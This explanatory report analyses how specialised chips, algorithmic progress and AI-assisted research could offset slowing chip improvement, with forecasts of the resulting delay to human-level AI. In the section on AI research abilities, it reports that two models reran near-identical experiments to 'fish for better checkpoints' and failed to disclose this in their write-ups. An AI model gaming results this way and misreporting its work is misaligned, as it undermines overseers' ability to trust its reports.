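Thompson and Spanuth explain why specialised chips were rare until recently. In the early 2000s, a CPU bought for a given price improved by 48% a year, so anyone who designed a special chip soon saw ordinary ones catch up. By 2008–2013 the rate had fallen to 8%. They compared one specialised chip with the series of CPUs that a buyer could get for the same money. The specialised chip is worth having if its initial speed advantage is at least

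((1 + *λ*)^*T* − 1) ÷ (*T* × ln(1 + *λ*))

where *λ* is the yearly improvement in CPUs and *T* is how many years the chip must stay in use to match the cost of the CPUs. *T* gets shorter as more chips share the cost of the design. With a design cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 per chip and a new CPU every four years, the break-even volumes are as follows.

| Speed advantage | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
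|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

So the slowdown in general-purpose chips itself made specialisation attractive. But the exact numbers don't carry over to AI. The formula implies that buyers in the bottom right cell keep the chip for about 17 years, whereas Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading AI chip typically comes out 3.9 years after the chip's release. AI chips also cost thousands of dollars each to make, so design is a much smaller share of the total cost.

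A simpler calculation suits AI chips better. The number of chips needed to recover the cost of a design is that cost divided by what each chip saves over its working life compared with buying a GPU. This example assumes that each chip saves $3,000 a year. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a leading-edge chip at about $80 million in 2018. For a more ambitious design with its own software, $500 million is an illustrative figure.

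| Fixed cost | Chips needed, four years' use | Chips needed, one year's use |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 6,700 | 27,000 |
| $500 million | 42,000 | 167,000 |

Broadcom shipped around 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would ship the highest number in the table in about three weeks, so design costs don't prevent the largest AI companies from specialising further. Much of the design cost goes to things other than engineers' pay. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) estimates that a dedicated inference chip takes about 65 engineer-years, or $26 million at $400,000 a year. A chip that works with only one model is harder to justify, because a better model may replace that model within a year, which would quadruple the required volume.

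Thompson and Spanuth describe specialisation as splitting computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. Work that many people will pay for gets its own chips and keeps improving quickly, while everything else stays on CPUs. CPU performance per dollar grows 8% a year, so it takes nine years to double. The split helps AI as long as neural networks remain the best approach. If human-level AI turned out to need something that didn't suit AI chips, its developers would start on CPUs, and today's specialisation would have made the switch harder.

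### Designing models and chips together

Developers can also change models to suit the hardware, which bitcoin miners can't do. The 4-bit results are an example, since Nvidia developed the number format and its training method together. The hybrid networks deal with the memory wall in a similar way. If the smaller model used attention in all 28 of its attention and Mamba layers, its KV cache would be about seven times as large, and the chip would have to read much more for each token.

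Agrusa and colleagues call theirs the strongest 4-bit training result so far at this scale, but their larger model has 30 billion weights, while Kimi K2.6 has a trillion. Testing the method on models that size is expensive because some failures appear only late in training. Leading developers also keep most details of their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell how much they have already gained from hybrids. Changing the model is probably the most promising way to keep getting more from specialised chips, but it makes hardware gains harder to separate from algorithmic progress, so a forecast should avoid counting the same savings as both.

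### Larger systems and closer memory

Faster links let chips spend less time waiting for one another. A B200 ran 4.4 times as fast in a 72-GPU rack as in a smaller server, which is among the largest recent gains of this kind. These gains are limited by the chip's existing peak speed. In the test runs that Epoch AI analysed, GPUs reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. From those levels, perfect networking and software could make them at most 1.5 times as fast where arithmetic is the limit and 3.3 times as fast where memory is.

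Nvidia already sells these racks in large numbers, so the main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory and packaging. More memory alone would not solve this, because it can be connected to a processor only through advanced packaging (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

A more radical option is to store data beside the arithmetic units, which avoids most of the energy used to access external memory. Taalas's chip, which has a model hard-wired into it, generates 17,000 tokens per second. Cerebras's wafers are slower but can run different models.

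Limited memory capacity keeps these designs from running the largest models, and SRAM is shrinking too slowly to fix that soon. Memory makers are also developing chips that do simple calculations inside or next to ordinary memory, which has far more capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* predicts that these chips will work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

### Analogue and optical computing

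Analogue chips combine storage and arithmetic completely. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage that represents an input, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, which gives the product of the input and the weight. The currents from many cells add up in a shared wire, so the chip computes a whole sum of products in one step without fetching any weights. Optical chips do something similar by dimming beams of light to multiply and combining them at a detector to add.

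In analogue chips, small errors in voltage or brightness become errors in the answer, and converting signals to digital form and back takes energy. Digital chips also keep improving. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) put digital neural-network chips at about 1 picojoule per operation and argued that an analogue chip would have to be at least ten times better to be worthwhile. Since digital chips would probably improve tenfold within five to ten years, it set a target of 0.01 picojoules. At its peak 8-bit speed and a power draw of about 1,000 watts, the B200 now uses roughly 0.2 picojoules per operation, so an analogue chip that met the 2017 target would still be about 20 times as efficient.

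Nobody has shown anything close to that on a large model. In 2025, the company Lightmatter described in *Nature* an optical processor that ran standard neural networks, including the language model BERT, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using about 80 watts, or 1.2 picojoules per operation. This showed that the method works, but the B200 uses less than half as much energy per 16-bit operation.

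A team at Microsoft Research described an analogue optical computer in the same journal later that year. The team projects that a full-sized version would use 0.002 picojoules per operation, about a hundred times less than a leading GPU. But the team's prototype holds 256 weights, and a large language model would need many modules, each accurate enough that errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

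## Could better algorithms, or AI itself, make up for slower chips?

Better algorithms could probably make up for slower chips for some years, because the cost of a given AI capability has been falling much faster than the cost of computation. But developers got part of that gain only by using more compute, and researchers need chips to find new algorithms. AI systems now do much of the work of AI research but can't yet replace the researchers. They also help design chips, though the measured gains so far are modest.

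### The price of a benchmark score

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score over three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

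Better chips explain little of the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score. If chips' price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, they account for 13% to 16% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. The price of a benchmark score falls by the same factor in 17 months.

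Part of the rest comes from changes in profit margins rather than better algorithms. A company can charge a premium until rivals' models match its model's score, and investors' money lets companies sell below cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these effects. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the price of reaching a given score with the best-value models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can offer them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data.

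Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves also start at about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that rate for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, between 2012 and 2023. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list two estimates, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, that also cover the later stages. They warn that recent rates are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into most models since 2024.

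| What improves | Rate per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given benchmark score | 13× | Roodman and Bye |
| The same, best-value models in 2024–2025 | 5–10× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same, without hardware and competition | 3× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Compute for a given pretraining result | 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| Compute for a given result, all stages of training | 3.5–10× | Cunningham and colleagues |
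| Price-performance of chips | 1.3–1.5× | Epoch AI; Del Sozzo and colleagues |

One of the two threefold rates applies to running models and the other to training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the rate for running models mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

It also works through a case where the costs are known. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now matches it for $73, about 600 times less. Roughly, cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software tuned to the chips by 2.5 and better data by 8. Hardware accounts for 28% of the fall, about twice its share of the fall in benchmark prices. Together, the other three factors cut the cost 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

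### Cheaper models and better models

The 13-fold figure applies only to things that some model can already do. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Higher spending on each run was associated with about half of the improvement in scores on GPQA Diamond, but with much less of it on their mathematics and software-engineering benchmarks.

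If distillation explains most of the fall in running costs, small, cheap models keep improving because developers keep training better large models for them to learn from. Slower chips that held back the large models would then eventually hold back the small ones too.

Some definitions of human-level AI include a price, so running costs also affect when it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, sets a limit of five times the cost of human labour. A system that at first cost 65 times as much as a person would meet that limit after a year if prices fell 13-fold in that time. Without better chips, prices would fall about 9-fold in a year, and the system would take less than two months longer to meet the limit. Slower chips could therefore delay the first such system more than they delay the later fall in its price.

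### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a second study led by Gundlach, investigates where the gains in training efficiency came from. The team tried to reproduce by experiment the estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They trained small transformers, with at most 29 million weights, and measured how much more compute the models needed when modern components were replaced with older ones. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time), multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes tested together gave a gain of only 7.9-fold.

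They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to early transformers. Another 3.7-fold came from a correction, published in 2022, to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. This correction also matters more at large scale. All the gains they count come to 3,360-fold together, and these two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

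Suppose developers keep using one modern transformer design and only train it with more compute each year. Its efficiency would seem to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, even though the design hasn't changed, but would not rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. This apparent gain would stop if compute stopped growing. Removing it from the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress would leave about 1.8-fold, which is still faster than chips improve.

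The correction could be too large. It extrapolates from tiny models to training runs of about 10²² FLOP, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. LSTMs might also have done better if anyone had tuned them at large scale as carefully as transformers. The experiments leave out training data, reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted formulas to hundreds of published models, found little sign that newer algorithms gained more from scale. But newer models in such historical data also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute.

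The nanochat comparison keeps its target fixed at the level of a small 2019 model, so its gains can't come from measuring at ever larger scale. Progress was nearly twofold a year, well above what Gundlach and colleagues' findings would suggest at that size, mainly because of better data. Selecting some of that data may have required larger models, so even this progress may not have been entirely independent of compute.

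Even if the experiments' results hold, progress could still continue on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If researchers expected it to stay flat, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with the chips they have. Nobody has tested this, since AI researchers have not had to work with flat compute for long.

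### Experiments use chips too

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its products, and the rest to experiments and other training that never reached users.

Slower chips would delay this research less if labour, whether from people or AI systems, could substitute for experiments. A careful researcher might learn as much from one well-chosen run as another does from ten. But some methods look useful only at large scale, so researchers can't test them with small runs. Two economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute by studying how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed, but their results were inconclusive.

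Suppose, as a rough estimate, that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold. Effective compute per dollar then grows 4.2-fold a year. If chips stopped improving, algorithms would have to improve 4.2-fold a year to keep up, which is 31% faster than now on a logarithmic scale.

But if chips stopped improving, researchers would also run fewer experiments than they otherwise would. Suppose that researchers account for a third of research costs and compute for the rest, and that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of research effort, an assumption Cunningham and colleagues base on past rates. Then algorithmic progress would eventually slow from threefold to 2.4-fold a year. To make up for the chips, that slower progress would have to speed up by 64% and stay at the faster rate. A single doubling of research effort would not be enough, because in the same model it would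 eventually make algorithms twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which is worth about two years of chip progress.

### Could AI keep improving software on the same chips?

Many people expect AI itself to provide the extra effort. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a modern version of this idea, the software-only singularity, AI repeatedly improves its own software without needing new chips.

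Cunningham and colleagues show why this doesn't follow automatically. Each discovery may be harder to make than the last, and the loop speeds up only if AI improves quickly enough to more than offset that. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in research inputs appears to raise efficiency by about the same percentage. Tripling effective compute has raised ECI by about seven points, which is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold (e-fold) increase. The feedback loop, in which more capable AI adds to research effort, therefore speeds up if each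 extra ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to that effort.

To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 ECI points since Anthropic first released its coding agent in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is too high, and that output rises by less than productivity on the tasks AI helps with. But the gain per point seems to be increasing, so the next few points may bring larger gains than the past average.

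Other evidence that AI is contributing more to AI research comes mainly from the companies developing it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, and in April 2026 its best model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up improvements in algorithms.

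The loop could also start and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even if AI eliminated all the compute that process uses, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results it can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and less with new network designs that only a large training run can test. They call the likely result a "growth spurt". One or two such spurts could still make up for several years of slower chips.

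### How much AI research can AI do?

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of several measures that would let outsiders follow how fast AI is building its successors.

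*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

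An AI company's own model did the rating, which is a reason for caution. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual figure also depends on how much Claude helps with the other tasks and how much time people spend supervising it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

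Outside tests have concentrated on the part of AI research that AI does worst, inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that teaches a model from its own mistakes. Neither system had seen that method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

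Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither explained this properly in its write-up, so a person had to check everything, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

Newer models had probably read about the human method in training but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one. This evidence comes from one method and a handful of attempts, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies on different questions.

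Such results go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Still, in a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did some of the organisation's real work, and none met its standard for employees. For now AI makes researchers faster, but their judgement and experiments still limit the pace of research.

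### AI that designs chips

AI can also help design chips. The best-known example is AlphaChip, which Google's researchers described in *Nature* in 2021. Its neural network places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time, and learns through reinforcement to keep wires short and limit crowding. Google said AlphaChip took less than six hours to match or beat layouts that took engineers months.

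Other specialists doubted this. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool, and often an old technique called simulated annealing, produced better layouts. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the network on other chips, which was central to the method, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand with an addendum. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU, which is good evidence that it works but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's private designs.

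The gains from AlphaChip are small in any case. Google reported that, in the blocks AlphaChip laid out, the wires were shorter than in its engineers' layouts by 3.2% for the TPU v5e, 4.5% for the v5p and 6.2% for the v6e. Even if the last figure meant a 6% improvement in the whole chip's price-performance, that would equal about two months of ordinary progress.

Nvidia has had larger gains on smaller parts. In 2022 its researchers reported that a reinforcement-learning system had designed an adder as fast as the one from standard design software but 25% smaller. Dally said the same year that moving Nvidia's library of standard cells to a new manufacturing process used to take ten people most of a year, and that an AI tool could now lay out 92% of the cells without breaking any design rules. This saves engineers' time but does not increase the transistor density the process allows.

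AI helps soonest with low-level code, because developers can test a new program within minutes and run it on chips they already own. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test programs, made one important routine in training Gemini 23% faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, since the routine was a small part of the work. In January 2026 another system, TTT-Discover, wrote code that runs a step in the protein model AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human-written version.

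Changes to circuits take more checking, because fixing a mistake in a manufactured chip can take months. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in a TPU's arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers had to verify that the simpler circuit still gave the right answers. Standard design software would have removed the same bits at a later stage. Faster verification could save more time than better layouts, but companies have published few measurements of how much AI speeds up verification.

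### Why factories respond more slowly

Part of chip manufacturing is computation, where the gains can be large. Before making a mask, engineers calculate how light will distort its pattern and adjust the pattern to compensate. Nvidia says its software does this about 40 times faster on GPUs than on CPUs, and that adding generative AI doubled the speed again. TSMC has adopted the software.

Most process research is physical, though. A wafer takes around three months to go through a leading-edge factory, and engineers often can't tell whether a change worked until the wafer comes out. AI can choose better experiments and find the causes of defects sooner, but it can't cut those three months to a day. A better process may also need new machines. Suppliers have to design, build and install them, and the factory then has to learn to make chips on them with few defects.

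These steps explain why a new manufacturing process takes five to seven years to reach high-volume production, by TSMC's estimate, while a new chip design takes only about 18 months to become working silicon. If both were started at the end of 2026, an AI-designed chip could be working by mid-2028, but the new process would not reach high volume until the early 2030s unless AI shortened the physical work as well.

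## How many years could slower chips add, and specialised chips save?

If AI developers' budgets kept growing as fast as they have since 2018, a complete halt in chip progress would delay even a target that needs a million times today's effective compute by only one to two years. If their budgets stopped growing, the same halt would delay it by three years or more. Specialised chips could shorten the delay by several months at today's pace of growth, and by somewhat more if growth were slower. The size of the delay depends a lot on how far away human-level AI is, and forecasters' estimates of that differ by about twenty years.

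### A formula for the delay

When effective compute grows by a constant factor every year, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = ln(gap) ÷ (ln *c* + ln *n* + ln *t* + ln *a*)

The gap is the effective compute that the target requires, divided by what the largest training run uses today. Four yearly growth factors determine how fast it closes: the speed of each chip (*c*), the number of chips (*n*), training time (*t*) and the efficiency of algorithms (*a*). Epoch AI's estimates of the first three, for the largest models since 2018, are 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53. For algorithms, 3 is a fairly cautious figure. Nobody knows the gap, so one million is only an illustration. Its natural logarithm is 13.8, and the natural logarithms of the four growth factors add up to 2.39, so closing the gap would take 13.8 / 2.39 = 5.8 years.

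If chips stop improving, ln 1.41 drops out of the sum and the wait rises to 6.7 years, assuming algorithms improve as fast as before. But researchers need chips for their experiments, so algorithmic progress may slow in proportion to the growth of compute. Without better chips, compute would grow 27% more slowly on a logarithmic scale. The same slowdown in algorithms would reduce their progress from threefold to about 2.2-fold a year and raise the wait to 7.9 years.

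| Number of chips and training time | Algorithms | Chips improving | Chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing | Unaffected | 5.8 years | 6.7 years |
| Keep growing | Slow in proportion to compute | 5.8 years | 7.9 years |
| Stop growing | Unaffected | 9.6 years | 12.6 years |
| Stop growing | Slow in proportion to compute | 21.7 years | Never |

The "never" is a little artificial, since researchers with a fixed stock of chips would surely find some improvements. But it shows that, with flat budgets, the result depends more on whether improving algorithms requires growing compute than on the chips.

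For given growth rates, the delay is a fixed fraction of the wait, however large the gap is. If chips stopped improving while everything else kept growing and algorithmic progress was unaffected, the wait would be 17% longer, so each extra factor of ten in the gap would add about two months to the delay.

The industry also doesn't expect a complete halt. Better manufacturing accounts for about three-quarters of the recent gains in 16-bit speed, and better design for the rest. If only the manufacturing gains ended, chips would still improve by about 10% a year, and the delay would be eight months if budgets grow and two years if they stay flat. TSMC still plans some increase in density, so the actual delay should be shorter still.

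### What a one-time gain saves

A specialised chip that provides *s* times as much computation per dollar brings the date forward by ln *s* divided by the same sum of growth terms. On paper, today's ASICs provide up to about 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's best GPU. A developer that gained all of that at once would save 0.4 years, and a tenfold gain would save about one year. If budgets stay flat and algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, these savings rise to 0.6 and 1.6 years, because compute would otherwise grow more slowly. If algorithmic progress does depend on compute, the savings nearly double, because researchers can also run more experiments on the better chips.

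A one-time gain raises the level of compute but not its growth rate, so it can only make up for a limited period without chip progress. If chips ordinarily improve by 41% a year, a 2.5-fold gain equals 2.7 years of improvement, and a tenfold gain equals 6.7 years. Fully offsetting a halt in chip progress would take a 7-fold gain in the 5.8-year case and a 27-fold gain in the 9.6-year case.

Google and Anthropic also can no longer get the full 2.5-fold gain, because they already rely heavily on ASICs. Recent growth rates therefore include part of that gain.

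### What the formula leaves out

Training runs can't keep getting longer at the recent rate. Over 5.8 years they would become almost twelve times as long, but recent runs could probably only triple in length before waiting for better technology made more sense. If training time triples and then stops growing, the wait is 6.5 years with improving chips and 7.8 years without them, so the delay from chips no longer improving grows from about twelve months to sixteen.

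The formula also treats spending as independent of how fast chips improve. If computation stopped getting cheaper, developers might spend less because each dollar bought less progress, or more because they had no reason to wait for the next generation of chips. The formula leaves out shortages of power, memory and training data. And it assumes that a model with enough effective compute will have the required abilities, although the model may need something that extra compute doesn't supply.

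### A forecast based on the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues go further by deriving the pace of algorithmic progress instead of assuming it. Their model forecasts time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and starts from two equations:

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. *F* can be any smooth function. The exponent *λ* measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research. A positive *β* means ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last.

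These two effects push algorithmic progress towards a steady pace. Progress faster than this slows down as the remaining ideas become too hard for the available compute, and slower progress speeds up because compute grows faster than the difficulty. In the long run, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. At compute's current growth rate, half of the adjustment happens within months.

If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, it follows that

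growth rate of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of total compute

where *γ* is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months and compute also grew at a steady rate. Both sides of the equation were therefore constant, which implies that *γ* was constant too.

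The team tested that implication on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic axes, time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line, with the same slope for both families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data. The estimated slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

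This is decent evidence for a stable link over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but there were only 30 data points, and the team inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattened slightly for the largest models. Working backwards from the same slope, the team estimated that algorithms had improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

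The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025, and assumes that compute keeps growing after that at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years.

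In the appendices, adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth then cuts growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Another check there, which allows for the flattening among the largest models, has a much larger effect. It lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven, because each further gain then needs more compute than the last.

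The forecast assumes that chips keep improving at their old rate throughout, so it doesn't measure the effect of slower chip progress. But the model implies that chip progress would matter more if spending growth slowed. If spending grew by 20% a year and chip price-performance by 40%, losing the chip gains would cut growth in time horizon by about two-thirds. If spending were flat, losing them would eventually stop that growth altogether.

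### How the forecast looks a year later

The expected slowdown in spending has not begun. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, and Anthropic's is growing even faster. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These figures fit the fast-growth part of the spending path that Whitfill and colleagues used, so we can't use them to check whether the path is right for the years after 2028.

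But the milestones are arriving early. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models in METR's November 2026 update complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. On the old trend, one-week tasks should have come around 2028, about two doublings, or 14 months, before one-month tasks. The version with slower spending put one-week tasks about two years after that.

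Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast also turned out too slow, was surprised as well. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours, about a working week. By March, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, one model was already at about 12 hours. She also warned that these figures had become very noisy, because METR had few long tasks and had only guessed how long some of them take people. The 95% interval for that model was 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, so its newest figures are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

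Noise alone is unlikely to explain the change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's earlier 2026 estimates, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Capability growth therefore sped up without a matching change in compute growth, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the two growth rates stay proportional.

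One explanation is that reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost while it was still a small and fast-growing part of training. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026 it had not slowed, and time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If that pace lasts, models would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027 and one-year tasks in mid-2028, about when Whitfill and colleagues expected compute growth to start slowing. The compute slowdown would then come too late to delay most of the milestones in their forecast.

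Their model also rules out a software-only singularity. Evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development is hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. If this meant that algorithms everywhere improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the millionfold gap would close in 4.0 years with improving chips and 4.4 without. Faster software progress would shrink the delay from a halt in chip progress to about five months. This assumes that the extra progress wouldn't depend on getting more chips, which is the point in dispute.

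### When funding stops growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) makes a simpler case for delay, based on the cost of a single training system. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion. The system planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and cost $22–28 billion. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of these systems would rise about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year.

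The cost of a training system was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies could not pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If funding stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

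In this scenario, better chips are the only remaining source of growth in compute after 2028, so the end of Moore's law would slow that growth far more after 2028 than before.

One-time gains would also save more time if growth were slower. When a commenter on Nesov's post suggested that Nvidia's profit margins might mostly disappear, Nesov replied that this could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which would save 2.8 of the 22 years. A 60% cut would buy 2.5 times as much computation per dollar, which is the full advantage that today's ASICs have on paper. At current growth rates, the same gain would save about five months.

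The 2050 forecast covers only compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and chips also kept improving, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year after funding levelled off. A 2,000-fold gain would then take 5.3 years, or 6.9 if chips stopped improving. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to growth in compute, the same gain would take about 12 years with improving chips.

Several replies suggested that the slowdown would be milder or come later. One commenter expected progress to trail compute by two or three years, because developers take time to learn to use larger systems well. A slowdown in compute by 2029 would then become obvious only around 2031 or 2032. Another estimated that AI chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and each chip's efficiency 1.2-fold. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

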